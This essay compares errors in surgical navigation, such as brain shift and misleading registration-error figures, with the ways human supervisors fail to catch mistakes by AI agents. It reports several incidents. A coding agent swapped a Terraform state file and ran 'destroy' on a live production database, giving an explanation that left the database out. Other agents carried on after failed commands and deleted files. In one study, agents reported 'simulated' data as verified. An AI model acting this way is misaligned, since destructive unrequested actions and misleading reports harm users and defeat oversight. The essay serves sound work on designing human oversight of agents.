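# What erroneous surgical navigation teaches about human oversight of AI agents

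## How surgical navigation works and how people supervise AI agents

Surgical navigation tracks a surgeon's instruments and shows their position on images of the patient. Surgeons use it where they can't see the target and an error of a few millimetres matters, as in the brain, spine and sinuses. It came into use in the 1990s and has spread since. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* (Wilson, Fontenot and colleagues, 2024) cites a database study in which the share of spinal fusions done with navigation rose from 0.38% in 2010 to 10.76% in 2017. If the scan no longer matches the patient, or the two are misaligned, the screen still shows a clear picture with the instrument in a plausible but wrong place.

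An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or code. The user who sets the task usually answers for the result, and learns what the agent is doing mostly from the agent's own display. Like a surgeon using navigation, the user is responsible for noticing and stopping the errors of a system whose workings they see only through a screen. Surgeons have supervised navigation for about thirty years, and its errors are documented in measurements, experiments and injury reports. This evidence could help people who oversee agents if the two kinds of supervision fail for the same reasons.

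### One navigated operation

*ReMIND* (Juvekar, Dorent and colleagues, 2024) presents images from 114 brain operations at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and describes the procedure the surgeons followed. Most of the patients had gliomas, tumours that often look like the healthy brain around them.

The procedure begins with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Hospitals generally take such scans several hours or days before surgery, according to a review by Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*. In Boston, software merged the different MRI series, and a neurosurgical fellow outlined the tumour on the merged images.

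In the operating room, the team secured the patient's head in a holder and attached a reference array to it. The array is a small rigid frame with four reflective spheres. A camera unit locates these spheres and a similar set on the pointer or instrument, so the system can calculate where the instrument's tip is relative to the array. If the head, holder and array all move together, the system can still locate the tip correctly. But the cameras do not track the brain, so if the array slips relative to the head, the tracking data may still look normal.

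The system still has to connect positions in the room with positions on the scan. This calculation is registration. In its common rigid form it looks for a rotation *R* and a shift *t* such that

*position on scan = R × position on patient + t*

The alignment consists of six numbers, three angles for the rotation and three distances for the shift. The Boston surgeons obtained them in two steps. They touched the bridge of the nose and the outer corners of both eyes with a tracked pointer, which gave a rough alignment. Then they collected a dense set of points across the skin, and an iterative closest point algorithm refined the fit. This algorithm pairs each touched point with the nearest point on the scanned skin surface, computes the rotation and shift that bring the pairs closest together, and repeats both steps. Finally, the surgeon inspected the alignment by eye and collected more points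 where it looked poor.

Skin is a convenient surface for registration, but it is soft. Taleb and colleagues describe alternatives that include adhesive markers, headbands and titanium screws in the skull. They conclude that invasive markers remain the gold standard for accuracy, since bone does not shift as skin does. Whatever the marker, rigid registration also assumes that the tissue has kept the shape it had in the scan, because it can turn and slide the scan but cannot bend it.

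From then on, the system applies the same six numbers to the tip of every tracked instrument, and the surgeon sees the tip move over the scan in real time. An error in the rotation or the shift displaces the tip on the screen without blurring the image.

The surgeon can also rely on sight and touch. Direct sight, usually through a microscope, shows the exposed surface, and touch distinguishes bone from soft tissue and sometimes tumour from brain. To test the navigation, the surgeon touches a landmark whose position is obvious and checks whether the screen shows the instrument there. Wilson and colleagues add their own landmarks. Before the scan, they place a 4 mm screw in the spinous process, the bony ridge at the back of a vertebra, at the top and bottom of the exposed spine. Later they touch the screw with a navigated instrument and check whether the tip lands on the bright metal in the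 image. They find the metal more reliable for this than natural bone. The workflow in *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* uses artificial landmarks that were not used for registration, and also compares the display with blood vessels on the brain's surface and with ultrasound. Some teams require a test of this kind. Under the protocol in *Electromagnetic navigation-guided TOES for parapharyngeal tumors*, which concerns tumours beside the throat, surgeons who have accepted a registration must still verify it with the probe before they remove any tumour.

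A fresh scan is the most informative source, but it takes time. The Boston surgeons took ultrasound images at up to three points in the operation, which took minutes. A new MRI took 1 to 1.5 hours, including temporarily closing the skull, safety procedures and fresh draping. After the MRI, the surgeons removed more tissue in 81 of the 114 cases. Navigation had not necessarily failed in all 81, because in some operations the surgeon ordered the scan because tumour remained and was hard to find.

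### The average benefit of navigation

Surgeons accept these limits because navigation seems to help. The most recent pooled result comes from *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement on Unexpected Return* (Singh, Sylvain and colleagues, 2026), which combined 21 studies, with 91,285 patients, of screws that anchor metal rods to the spine. The odds of a repeat operation to correct the hardware were about half as high with navigation as with freehand placement (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.77). The odds of any unexpected return to the operating room were also lower with navigation (odds ratio 0.63, 0.51 to 0.77). Reoperations for other reasons, such as infection, did not differ significantly, as expected of a tool that only improves aim.

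Surgeons revised hardware in 1.50% of navigated patients and 1.35% of freehand patients. Singh and colleagues explain that these raw percentages look different from the pooled ratio because the percentages group all patients together, while the ratio combines comparisons made within each study. Surgeons also used navigation more often for deformity, trauma and long constructs, where complications are more likely. The evidence is weak because 19 of the 21 studies were retrospective, the risk of bias was high overall, and follow-up averaged only six to seven months.

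If the association is causal and 1.35% is the freehand rate, halving the odds would prevent hardware revisions in about seven patients per thousand. For sinus surgery, the review *Skull-Base Surgery* cites an older pooled analysis by Vreugdenburg and colleagues that found an odds ratio of 0.36 for major complications with image guidance. So despite its errors, navigation probably prevents more harm than it causes, and a surgeon who switched it off because of them would probably do worse on average.

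### One agent task

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets an agent operate a web browser, run code and handle files inside a sealed-off software environment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use it. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to an online cart.

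The user types an instruction, and the agent replies with a list of planned steps that the user can edit before the agent acts. The agent then carries out the plan through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program outside the language model, such as to open a page, click a button or read a file. Each tool returns a result as text or an image, which the model uses to choose the next call. The system must ask for approval before an action that it cannot reverse, such as a payment. When the agent finishes, it presents its answer with a summary of how it got there.

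The agent's errors depend a good deal on what it retains between these calls. The language model has no continuous view of the cart or the files. It works from its context, a running record of the instruction, the plan and the results that tools have returned. This record is the agent's world model, meaning the picture of the situation that a system acts on. In surgical navigation, the world model is the registered scan. Ground truth is the actual state of the patient, the files or the website, regardless of what the display shows. A world model becomes stale when it was correct when recorded but is no longer true. For example, if an agent reads a file at 10:00 and a colleague edits it at 10:30, the old text stays in the record until the agent reads the file again.

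The record can also lose information, because context space is limited and many agents replace older material with summaries on long tasks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. One described an agent that made an important technical decision, then forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere in the project. Another found that agents began to do "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. These remarks date from the summer of 2025, so they illustrate a kind of failure but are poor evidence of how often current agents fail this way.

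Throughout, the supervisor sees the trace, the agent's displayed record of steps, reasons and screenshots. In Magentic-UI, the trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and periodic screenshots, beside a live view of the browser. Participants found it verbose and repetitive. In the pizza task, one participant also added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

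Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the output afterwards, but rarely watched the agent at work. They tended to assume that the agent had done what the plan said and that passing tests guaranteed correct code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and most delegated small tasks, for which a quick glance may be reasonable. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly divide oversight into auditing after the fact, real-time monitoring and steering.

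*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each action as impossible once agents execute long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The supervisor therefore judges the agent's work at only a few points, and how well they judge depends on the information available to them at each one.

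### Evidence besides the agent's own account

Plans, stated reasons, progress summaries and final reports all come from the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that such accounts can mislead. An agent may misstate what a tool returned, give reasons that did not drive its actions, or leave a failure out of its report. The supervisor can often look elsewhere:

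- The live website or account, which in the pizza task would have settled the matter in seconds.
- The files themselves, and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of each file before and after the agent's changes that ordinary software computes.
- The finished program, which the supervisor can run, and tests that someone other than the agent wrote.
- Logs that a database, web server or operating system keeps on its own account.
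- The original pages behind an answer, such as a museum's price list.
- The answer of a second agent to the same request. One of the developers in the interviews does this for safety, though two agents may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Screenshots fall between the two groups because they are part of the trace but come from the browser, not the model. They can contradict the agent's text, but someone has to look at them to notice, and an old screenshot is as outdated as any other old record.

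An independent check tests a result without relying on the data or assumptions being tested. Some checks are more independent than others. Wilson's screw tests the alignment and tracking near one vertebra, so it could miss an error further along the spine. A test that an agent wrote for its own code may catch a slip in the code, but if the agent misunderstood the request, the test is probably based on the same misunderstanding and will pass. It therefore helps to ask which errors a given check could reveal.

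### Automation bias, inattention and lack of skill

When a supervisor misses an error, people often attribute it to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong direction from the system, as when a surgeon keeps drilling along the displayed path although the bone feels wrong. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a surgeon skips their usual test of a landmark because the screen shows no warning.

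Kahn and colleagues also count reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. A narrower definition is more helpful for comparing fields, because other failures look the same from outside but need different remedies. Inattention means the person was not looking, whether from tiredness, distraction or repetition. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying attention to what they approve after many prompts. Fewer, better-placed prompts might help. Lack of skill means the person looked at the right evidence but could not interpret it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted having to trust the model on libraries that he or she had never used. Training could help with that, but a more prominent warning would not. Mitchell and colleagues add that prolonged use of automation may erode the skill.

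One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether the person would find the error if only the system's suggestion were removed. If so, they were probably deferring to the system, and if not, they were not looking or did not know what to look for. Ordinary observation seldom settles this. In the pizza case, the participant believed the log, but it is unclear whether they saw the cart and preferred the log or never looked at the cart.

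A silent defect is an error that sets off no alarm and passes the checks provided. If the surgeon also has no contrary evidence within reach, none of the labels fits. Following the display is then a reasonable decision with a bad result, and the fault lies in what the system and the procedure made available.

### Comparing the two systems

*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines how surgeons monitor and verify the work of robotic systems and intervene in it. It follows the sense-think-act sequence from robotics. Sensing covers navigation and registration, thinking covers AI-based planning, and acting covers the robot's movement and force. An error in sensing passes into every later stage, however good the planning and the mechanics are. An AI agent fits the same sequence, since it reads a page, chooses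 a step and makes a tool call.

Cho and colleagues discuss agentic systems in one paragraph, as a possible source of ideas for surgery. They suggest that a surgical robot could be easier to question and override if it used agents that set out their plans in explicit, readable steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give some reason for doubt, concluding that describing and summarising an agent's steps does not adequately help people verify them. Mitchell and colleagues work in the opposite direction from Cho, applying decades of research on automation, including work from aviation, to the oversight of AI agents. No full comparison of navigation errors and agent errors seems to have been published, and the Cho and Mitchell papers come closest to one.

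The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | Surgical navigation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The patient's body on the table | The actual files, website or account |
| World model | The registered scan | The record of instructions and tool results |
| Link between the two | Registration and tracking | Reading the world through tool calls |
| What the supervisor sees | Instrument tip on the scan | The trace and final report |
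| Moment of acceptance | Accepting the registration | Approving a plan or an action |
| Independent check | A landmark left out of the registration; a fresh scan | Opening the file or cart; a test by someone else |
| Who acts | The surgeon, or a robot under supervision | The agent |

Some rows match better than others. Registration is a single, explicit calculation that the surgeon can inspect and repeat, while an agent builds up its record piecemeal, and nobody aligns that record with the world at any one moment. The last row is the loosest match, because in ordinary navigation the surgeon holds the instrument and feels the tissue, whereas the user of an agent may have no contact with the work until it is finished.

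A table like this can make almost any two systems look alike, but a comparison tells us little unless the same mechanism causes the error in both. A brain scan becomes outdated when the brain moves, just as a file listing becomes outdated when someone deletes a file. In both cases, the system recorded the world, the world changed, and nothing updated the record. A remedy that works for one, such as looking again before an irreversible step, should therefore work for the other. An agent that reports the contents of a file that never existed resembles a navigation system that shows the instrument's tip in the wrong place, because both present false information as fact. But the navigation system has misplaced a real measurement, while the agent has made up the contents, so experience with misaligned scans offers little guidance on how to prevent the agent's error.

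## Brain shift and the scan that no longer matches the patient

Brain shift is the movement of the brain away from its position on the scan. *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors* (Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues, 2021) defines it more broadly, as anything that breaks the assumption that the head and its contents form one rigid body. Brain shift makes the scan out of date, often before the surgeon has removed any tumour.

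### How far the brain moves, and how early

The brain floats in cerebrospinal fluid inside the skull. When the surgeon opens the skull and then the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, some of this fluid drains away and the brain loses part of its support. *Models and tissue mimics for brain shift simulations* describes this loss as the main cause of brain shift. Gravity pulls the tissue down, swelling can push it outwards, and once the surgeon removes the tumour, the surrounding tissue sinks into the cavity.

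In *Measurement of Intraoperative Brain Surface Deformation Under a Craniotomy*, Maurer, Hill and colleagues measured how early this begins. They studied 21 patients operated on in 1996 and 1997, who were awake while the surgeons mapped areas for speech and movement. The mapping left nearly an hour between two measurements of the exposed brain, both taken before any tumour was removed. Each time, the surgeon touched about 56 points on the brain's surface with a tracked probe, and software compared them with the same surface on the MRI.

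Maurer and colleagues excluded two patients whose skulls no longer matched the registration. In the other 19, the unopened dura lay an average of 1.2 mm from its position on the scan. About an hour later, with the dura open, the brain surface had sunk by an average of 4.4 mm, and after the mapping by 5.6 mm. In 10 of the 19 patients, about a tenth of the points had sunk by more than 10 mm by the second measurement of the brain surface.

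*Serial Intraoperative MR Imaging of Brain Shift* (Nabavi, Black and colleagues, 2001) followed 25 patients through whole operations. The scanner had a gap in which two surgeons could work, so the team could take four or more scans without moving the patient. In 20 patients the brain's surface sank before the surgeon removed any tumour, and in four it first bulged outwards. One patient, who had previously had radiation therapy, showed no shift. The maximum surface movement ranged from almost nothing with small tumours to 5 cm with large ones.

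The sinking surface first compressed the deeper tissue, which then expanded back towards the opening when the surgeon removed the tissue above it. In two patients the expanding tissue closed the surgical cavity completely. Nabavi and colleagues argue that, because the movement can reverse, interpolating between scans from the start and end of an operation cannot give the brain's position partway through.

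Other series report smaller maximum shifts. The review by Bayer, Maier and colleagues (2017), *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery*, gives maxima of 13.4 mm after the dura is open and 23.8 mm after tumour removal. Shift at the deep edge of the tumour probably matters most to the surgeon, because that edge is hard to see and determines where to stop. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* cites an average shift of 5.1 mm at the deep edge, and a series in which that edge moved by more than 3 mm in 66% of cases.

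A surgeon who sees that the brain's surface has sunk by 5 mm cannot correct for it by subtracting 5 mm from every position on the screen. In one series that Bayer and colleagues cite, the main direction of movement was on average 60 degrees away from the direction of gravity. *Measurement and analysis of brain deformation during neurosurgery* (2003) also concludes that movement at the surface does not always predict movement at the tumour.

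### Why the display stays sharp

The navigation system uses the head holder to track the skull, not the brain. When the brain sinks, the reference array and the six numbers from registration don't change, and the picture stays just as sharp because the system draws it from the stored scan.

Maurer and colleagues measured both the skull and the brain in their 19 patients and found that the brain had moved relative to the skull. A marker fixed to the skull stayed within 0.3 to 0.4 mm of its registered position on average, while the brain surface was 4 to 6 mm from where the scan showed it. They warned that the standard measures of registration and tracking error would not detect this kind of inaccuracy.

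The surgeon's own accuracy check can also miss brain shift. If the surgeon touches the edge of the skull opening with the pointer, the screen will show the tip in the right place, because the bone has not moved. A blood vessel on the brain's surface is a better landmark because it moves with the tissue, but it shows little about the deep edge of the tumour. Surgeons know that brain shift happens and can often see the surface sink, but they usually cannot tell from the display how far the target has moved, or in which direction.

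### Vertebrae that moved after the scan

Bone does not deform as the brain does, but the bones of the spine move relative to each other. Fan, Mirza and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Stereovision-Updated Versus Preoperative CT-Based Image Guidance*, tested how much error this could cause in six pig cadavers. They put 18 tiny screws in each spine as markers and scanned each animal on its back with the lower spine strongly arched, then turned it onto its front for surgery. They deliberately exaggerated the change in posture, and the curve of the lower spine changed by an average of 48 degrees.

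They registered the old scan to the whole exposed spine, using ten of the markers. The average error at the other eight was 8.37 mm. Errors were largest at the vertebrae at the two ends, averaging 16.45 and 12.19 mm across their markers. A single rotation and shift cannot fit a spine whose curve has changed, so an alignment that fits the middle leaves the ends out of place.

Fan and colleagues compared this with their own system, in which a handheld stereo camera photographed the exposed bone and software moved each vertebra in the old scan to match. Their system reduced the average error to 2.81 mm. With a new CT scan taken in the operating position, the error was 0.49 mm, so almost all of the original error came from the change in posture.

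An experienced surgeon then placed 34 screws with each method, without knowing which was in use. With the old scan, six screws broke through the inner side of the pedicle, the narrow bridge of bone beside the spinal canal, by 4.5 to 14 mm. None broke through by more than 4 mm with the updated scan. But the surgeon was instructed to follow the screen and suspend clinical judgement. Fan and colleagues write that a surgeon would normally notice such a deep breach from the screw's track before placing the screw.

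The experiment therefore shows how far a stale scan can mislead someone who relies on it alone, but gives little evidence of how often patients come to harm. Registering three vertebrae at a time and navigating only one of them reduced the error to 1.92 mm without any new device. Some of the authors also had a commercial interest in the camera system. Even the updated scan may have become stale. Screws placed later in the sequence tended to break through the bone more, and Fan and colleagues suggest this was because inserting the earlier screws had moved the vertebrae again.

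### What the remedies cost and leave uncorrected

Ultrasound is the quickest way to get a new picture of the brain. According to Bayer and colleagues, one set of images takes about five minutes. Software can then align the old MRI with the ultrasound, so the surgeon sees the MRI's detail in the corrected position. In one German series that Gerard and colleagues describe, surgeons missed the target in five of 19 operations without ultrasound and in none of 15 with it, although the comparison was retrospective.

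Ultrasound correction works less well as the operation proceeds. Gerard and colleagues report a series by Riva and others in which ultrasound reduced the average misalignment from 5.9 to 2.7 mm before the surgeon opened the dura, but only from 7.5 to 6.7 mm after tumour removal. The software could turn and slide the MRI but not bend it to match the brain, which had changed shape by then. Image quality also varies with the person holding the probe, and ultrasound separates tumour from healthy tissue less clearly than MRI.

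A new MRI scan during surgery gives the best picture, but it usually needs a shielded room with its own scanner and staff. Mosteiro, Di Somma and colleagues (2022), in *Is intraoperative ultrasound more efficient than magnetic resonance in neurosurgical oncology?*, compared 50 operations that used MRI with 17 that used ultrasound at a hospital in Barcelona.

| | MRI | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 450 minutes | 209 minutes |
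| Average cost of treatment | €10,893 | €7,673 |
| Share of that cost for the imaging device | €833 | €67 |
| Patients with at least 90% of the tumour removed | 70% | 60% |

The scans probably account for only part of the four-hour difference. The MRI operations took place between 2013 and 2016 and the ultrasound operations in 2021 and 2022, and patients were not randomly assigned. *Advances in Intraoperative Glioma Tissue Sampling and Infiltration Assessment* cites a randomised trial from 2011 in which MRI added about one hour. In that trial and another from 2014, surgeons removed the whole tumour more often when they had MRI during the operation.

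An MRI is accurate only for the moment of the scan, because the brain keeps moving afterwards. In 13 of the 25 patients that Nabavi and colleagues followed, the brain expanded between the end of tumour removal and the last scan. A single scan during surgery gives the surgeon a newer image, but it starts to go out of date as soon as the operation resumes.

Deformation models use software to bend the old scan into the brain's new shape. Chrisochoides, Fedorov and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Dynamic Data Driven Deformable Registration for Image-Guided Neurosurgery*, describe one that starts from a new MRI. The software selects small blocks with distinctive detail in the old scan and searches for each one in the new scan. This gives a displacement for each block, but some matches are wrong and most of the brain lies between blocks. To fill the gaps, the software treats the brain as an elastic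 mesh and solves

*(K + HᵀSH) U = HᵀSD*

Here *D* contains the measured block displacements and *U* the unknown displacements of the mesh points. *K* describes how strongly the tissue resists deformation, *H* relates the mesh points to the blocks, and *S* gives more weight to the more reliable matches. The solution balances fitting the measurements against keeping the deformation physically plausible. The software then discards the blocks that fit worst and solves the equation again.

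Computing time is no longer the main obstacle, since one version took less than two minutes on average on a single workstation. A model of this general type improved the alignment for a large share of patients, especially those with large shifts, in a study of 33 cases by Garlapati, Roy and colleagues, *More accurate neuronavigation data provided by biomechanical modeling instead of rigid registration* (2014). But the basic method assumes that all the tissue in the old scan still exists. Once the surgeon has removed a large tumour, part of the mesh corresponds to an empty cavity, and Chrisochoides and colleagues write that more computing power cannot correct this. Later versions remove the missing tissue from the mesh and are more accurate, but they still need a new scan. The model therefore makes re-imaging more useful but does not replace it.

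### An agent that deleted the wrong infrastructure

AI agents also act on records that no longer match the world. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, lost the platform's entire database this way on 26 February 2026. He describes the incident, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform's world model is its state file, which lists the resources it manages.

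1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no state file, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create new ones.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates through AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
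4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion as planned and would use Terraform's "destroy" command. It explained that this would be cleaner, because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let it proceed.
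6. Terraform deleted everything in the state file, including the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

Grigorev discovered the loss when he opened the course platform and found it offline. The database held two and a half years of student work. AWS staff found a backup he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

The old state file described the live platform well enough for Terraform to delete it, but the assumption that the current state file covered only the new resources was out of date. That assumption was reasonable until the agent changed the file in step 4, and the explanation in step 5 still depended on it. Checking the state file just before the deletion would have shown that it included the live database.

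Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. He had also caught the first problem, when he could see a list of resources. Before the deletion, he had the agent's explanation for using the command, which sounded plausible but did not name the database. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that he ran the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. A prompt might have given him another chance to stop, but only a list of what Terraform was about to delete would have revealed the mistake.

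The loss of files through Google's Gemini CLI in July 2025 had a simpler cause. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that the agent's command to create a folder had failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and tried to move his files there one by one. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file received the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. The agent's picture of the file system was wrong from the start, so this case resembles a failed registration more than brain shift, but listing the folder's contents after the first move would have exposed either kind of error.

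Newer models have made related mistakes. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining why GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The model had tried to make the system's name for the user's home folder refer to a temporary folder, but it deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access without the usual protections.

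### Wrong states that persist in long tasks

Single incidents cannot show whether agents tend to keep a false picture. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them question-answering tasks carried out by teams of agents. A language model read the full record of each run and identified where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it.

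In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept a wrong state and used it again. Where Wang and colleagues could time the error, it typically began about a fifth of the way through the run, and most of the run passed before it showed in the result. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that its distances to nearby gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

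An agent, a tool or a verifier raised a concern in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which partly explains why the sample contains no successful corrections. An agent that noticed its error and recovered would usually have succeeded, so its run would not have been included. The study has no human check of the full annotations, but in 59% of the runs that already had a human label for where the error occurred, the study placed the error within one step of that label.

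The errors were also mostly of a different kind from brain shift. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of them and fabricated facts or results for 26%. Only one run's error originated in a fault in the outside environment. Wang and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have reached the error in 41 of the 95 runs, or 43%, but they did not rerun the tasks to test this. The study provides good evidence that agents can persist in a wrong belief, but little evidence of how often a correct belief becomes outdated.

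### How often an agent should look again

A simple calculation shows why the length of a task matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measured agent. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that some fact the agent relies on changes, independently of the other steps. The chance that at least one fact has changed after *n* steps is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

The chance that the agent's record is out of date is 9.6% after 10 steps and about 39% after 50. If the agent re-reads all the relevant facts every 10 steps, the count starts again each time, so the chance stays below 10%. The chance that something changes during the whole task is still about 39%, but the agent has less time to act on the old version.

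The timing of a check can matter more than its frequency. If an agent deletes files only at step 50, re-reading them at step 10 helps little, but a single check immediately before the deletion would remove most of the risk. Changes are also unevenly spread over a task. In Grigorev's case, the decisive change came when the agent replaced the state file, so the obvious times to check were after that replacement and before the deletion.

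Surgery only partly resembles the calculation. Brain shift is close to certain and continues throughout the operation, so the surgeon knows in advance that the scan will become inaccurate, whereas an agent's user may not know which of a thousand recorded facts has changed. In both fields, though, the work itself often makes the record out of date, because surgeons move the brain when they remove tissue and agents change files when they run commands.

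### Why agents still do not look again

Brain shift and the stale state file are similar mechanisms, but getting up-to-date information is much harder in surgery. A surgeon has good reason to ration new MRIs, because each one means stopping the operation and may keep the patient under anaesthetic for an extra hour. An agent has much less reason to skip a new check before a deletion, because it can list a folder or query a database in seconds, usually without disturbing anything, and the result can be exact.

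Limited time and context still play some part. An agent that checked everything at every step would be slow, and each reading would fill some of its context. Users also want speed. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before certain actions, but Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some programmers prefer to let it act more freely, partly to save time.

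A more basic reason may be that nothing prompts the agent to check. An old tool result stays in its context as ordinary text and can look just like a current one unless the software marks it as out of date. Similarly, a command the agent has given can look like one that succeeded. In the Gemini case, the agent gave a command to create a folder and carried on as though the folder existed.

Reading more often would not be enough if agents ignored what they read. In 41 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the contrary evidence was already in an agent's input. Agents have to replace the old belief with the new reading, and for dangerous actions it is safer if ordinary software enforces this, for example by refusing a deletion when the current list of resources includes a live database.

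Grigorev has since moved in this direction. He keeps the state file in shared storage instead of on one laptop, and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, so he reviews every plan and runs deletions himself. He had also relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. Now a program restores the database from the latest backup every night and runs a query to check that the copy works.

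## An accuracy figure that does not measure error at the target

Brain shift spoils an alignment that was good at the start of the operation, but an alignment can also be wrong from the beginning. Many navigation systems display an error in millimetres as soon as they have registered the patient, which protects the surgeon less than it seems to. That number usually describes how closely the markers fit. The surgeon needs to know how far off the display is at the tumour, which the system cannot measure.

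### Three errors with similar names

A fiducial is a point that the system uses for registration, such as an adhesive marker on the scalp or a screw in the skull. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, recalls that in the early 1990s laboratories described the errors of this process with terms such as "shift error" and "distance error", which they defined inconsistently or not at all. His group at Vanderbilt University proposed three terms that are now standard:

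- Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's true position and the position recorded for it. Skin that gives way under the pointer is one cause.
- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance that remains between matching markers after the software has aligned them.
- Target registration error (TRE) is the distance, after alignment, between the true and displayed positions of a point that the alignment did not use, such as the edge of a tumour.

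Engineers usually give each as a root mean square, which means that they square the distances, average them and take the square root.

Nobody knows the FLE in a particular registration, because the markers' true positions are unknown. The TRE at a deep tumour is also unknown, because the surgeon cannot touch the tumour to check. The software has the FRE because it has just minimised it, and Taleb and colleagues point out that this is the only indicator of accuracy a system can measure during registration. FRE is therefore a proxy signal, meaning a quantity that is shown because it is easy to measure and is read as if it measured correctness. *Registration Metrics*, a page from University College London's MPHY0026 course, tells students who can measure only FRE to report it as FRE and never as the accuracy of their system.

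### What the formulas predict

Two formulas connect the three errors. The first is

*mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × mean FLE²*

where *N* is the number of markers and "mean" refers to the average over many registrations with the same equipment. The factor comes from counting. Four markers have 12 coordinates, each with some error. The software can adjust only six numbers, so it absorbs about half of the error into the alignment and leaves the other half as visible misfit. With four markers, 1 − 2/4 is indeed one half.

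Fitzpatrick and West (1998) derived an approximate formula for the error at a target:

*mean TRE² ≈ (mean FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]*

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 refer to the principal axes of the marker arrangement, which are three perpendicular lines through its centre that follow the directions of its spread. Each *d* is the distance from the target to one axis, and each *f* is the root-mean-square distance from the markers to the same axis. The term outside the square brackets is the error in the shift, which affects every point equally. The fractions describe the error in the rotation, which grows with distance from the markers, just as a small turn of the wrist moves the far end of a stick more than the near end.

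Suppose there are four markers and the FLE is 2 mm. The expected FRE is √(0.5 × 4), or 1.4 mm. At the centre of the markers every *d* is zero, so the expected TRE is √(4/4), or 1.0 mm. At a target where the three ratios sum to 24, the expected TRE is √(1 × (1 + 8)), or 3.0 mm. If the markers lie 30 mm from each axis, the ratios reach that sum at a target about 10 cm from the markers' centre. This is a realistic distance between markers on top of the head and a tumour near the base of the skull. The table shows these figures for other arrangements.

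| Arrangement (FLE 2 mm) | FRE | TRE at the markers' centre | TRE at the distant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four markers | 1.4 mm | 1.0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Four markers, twice as far apart | 1.4 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Twenty markers, original spread | 1.9 mm | 0.4 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Four markers that all slip 5 mm together | 1.4 mm | 5.1 mm | 5.8 mm |

Spreading the markers out nearly halves the error at the distant target, but FRE stays the same because the first formula doesn't depend on where the markers are. Adding markers makes the alignment more accurate but raises FRE. A surgeon who chose among the four arrangements by FRE would reject the one with twenty markers, which is the best.

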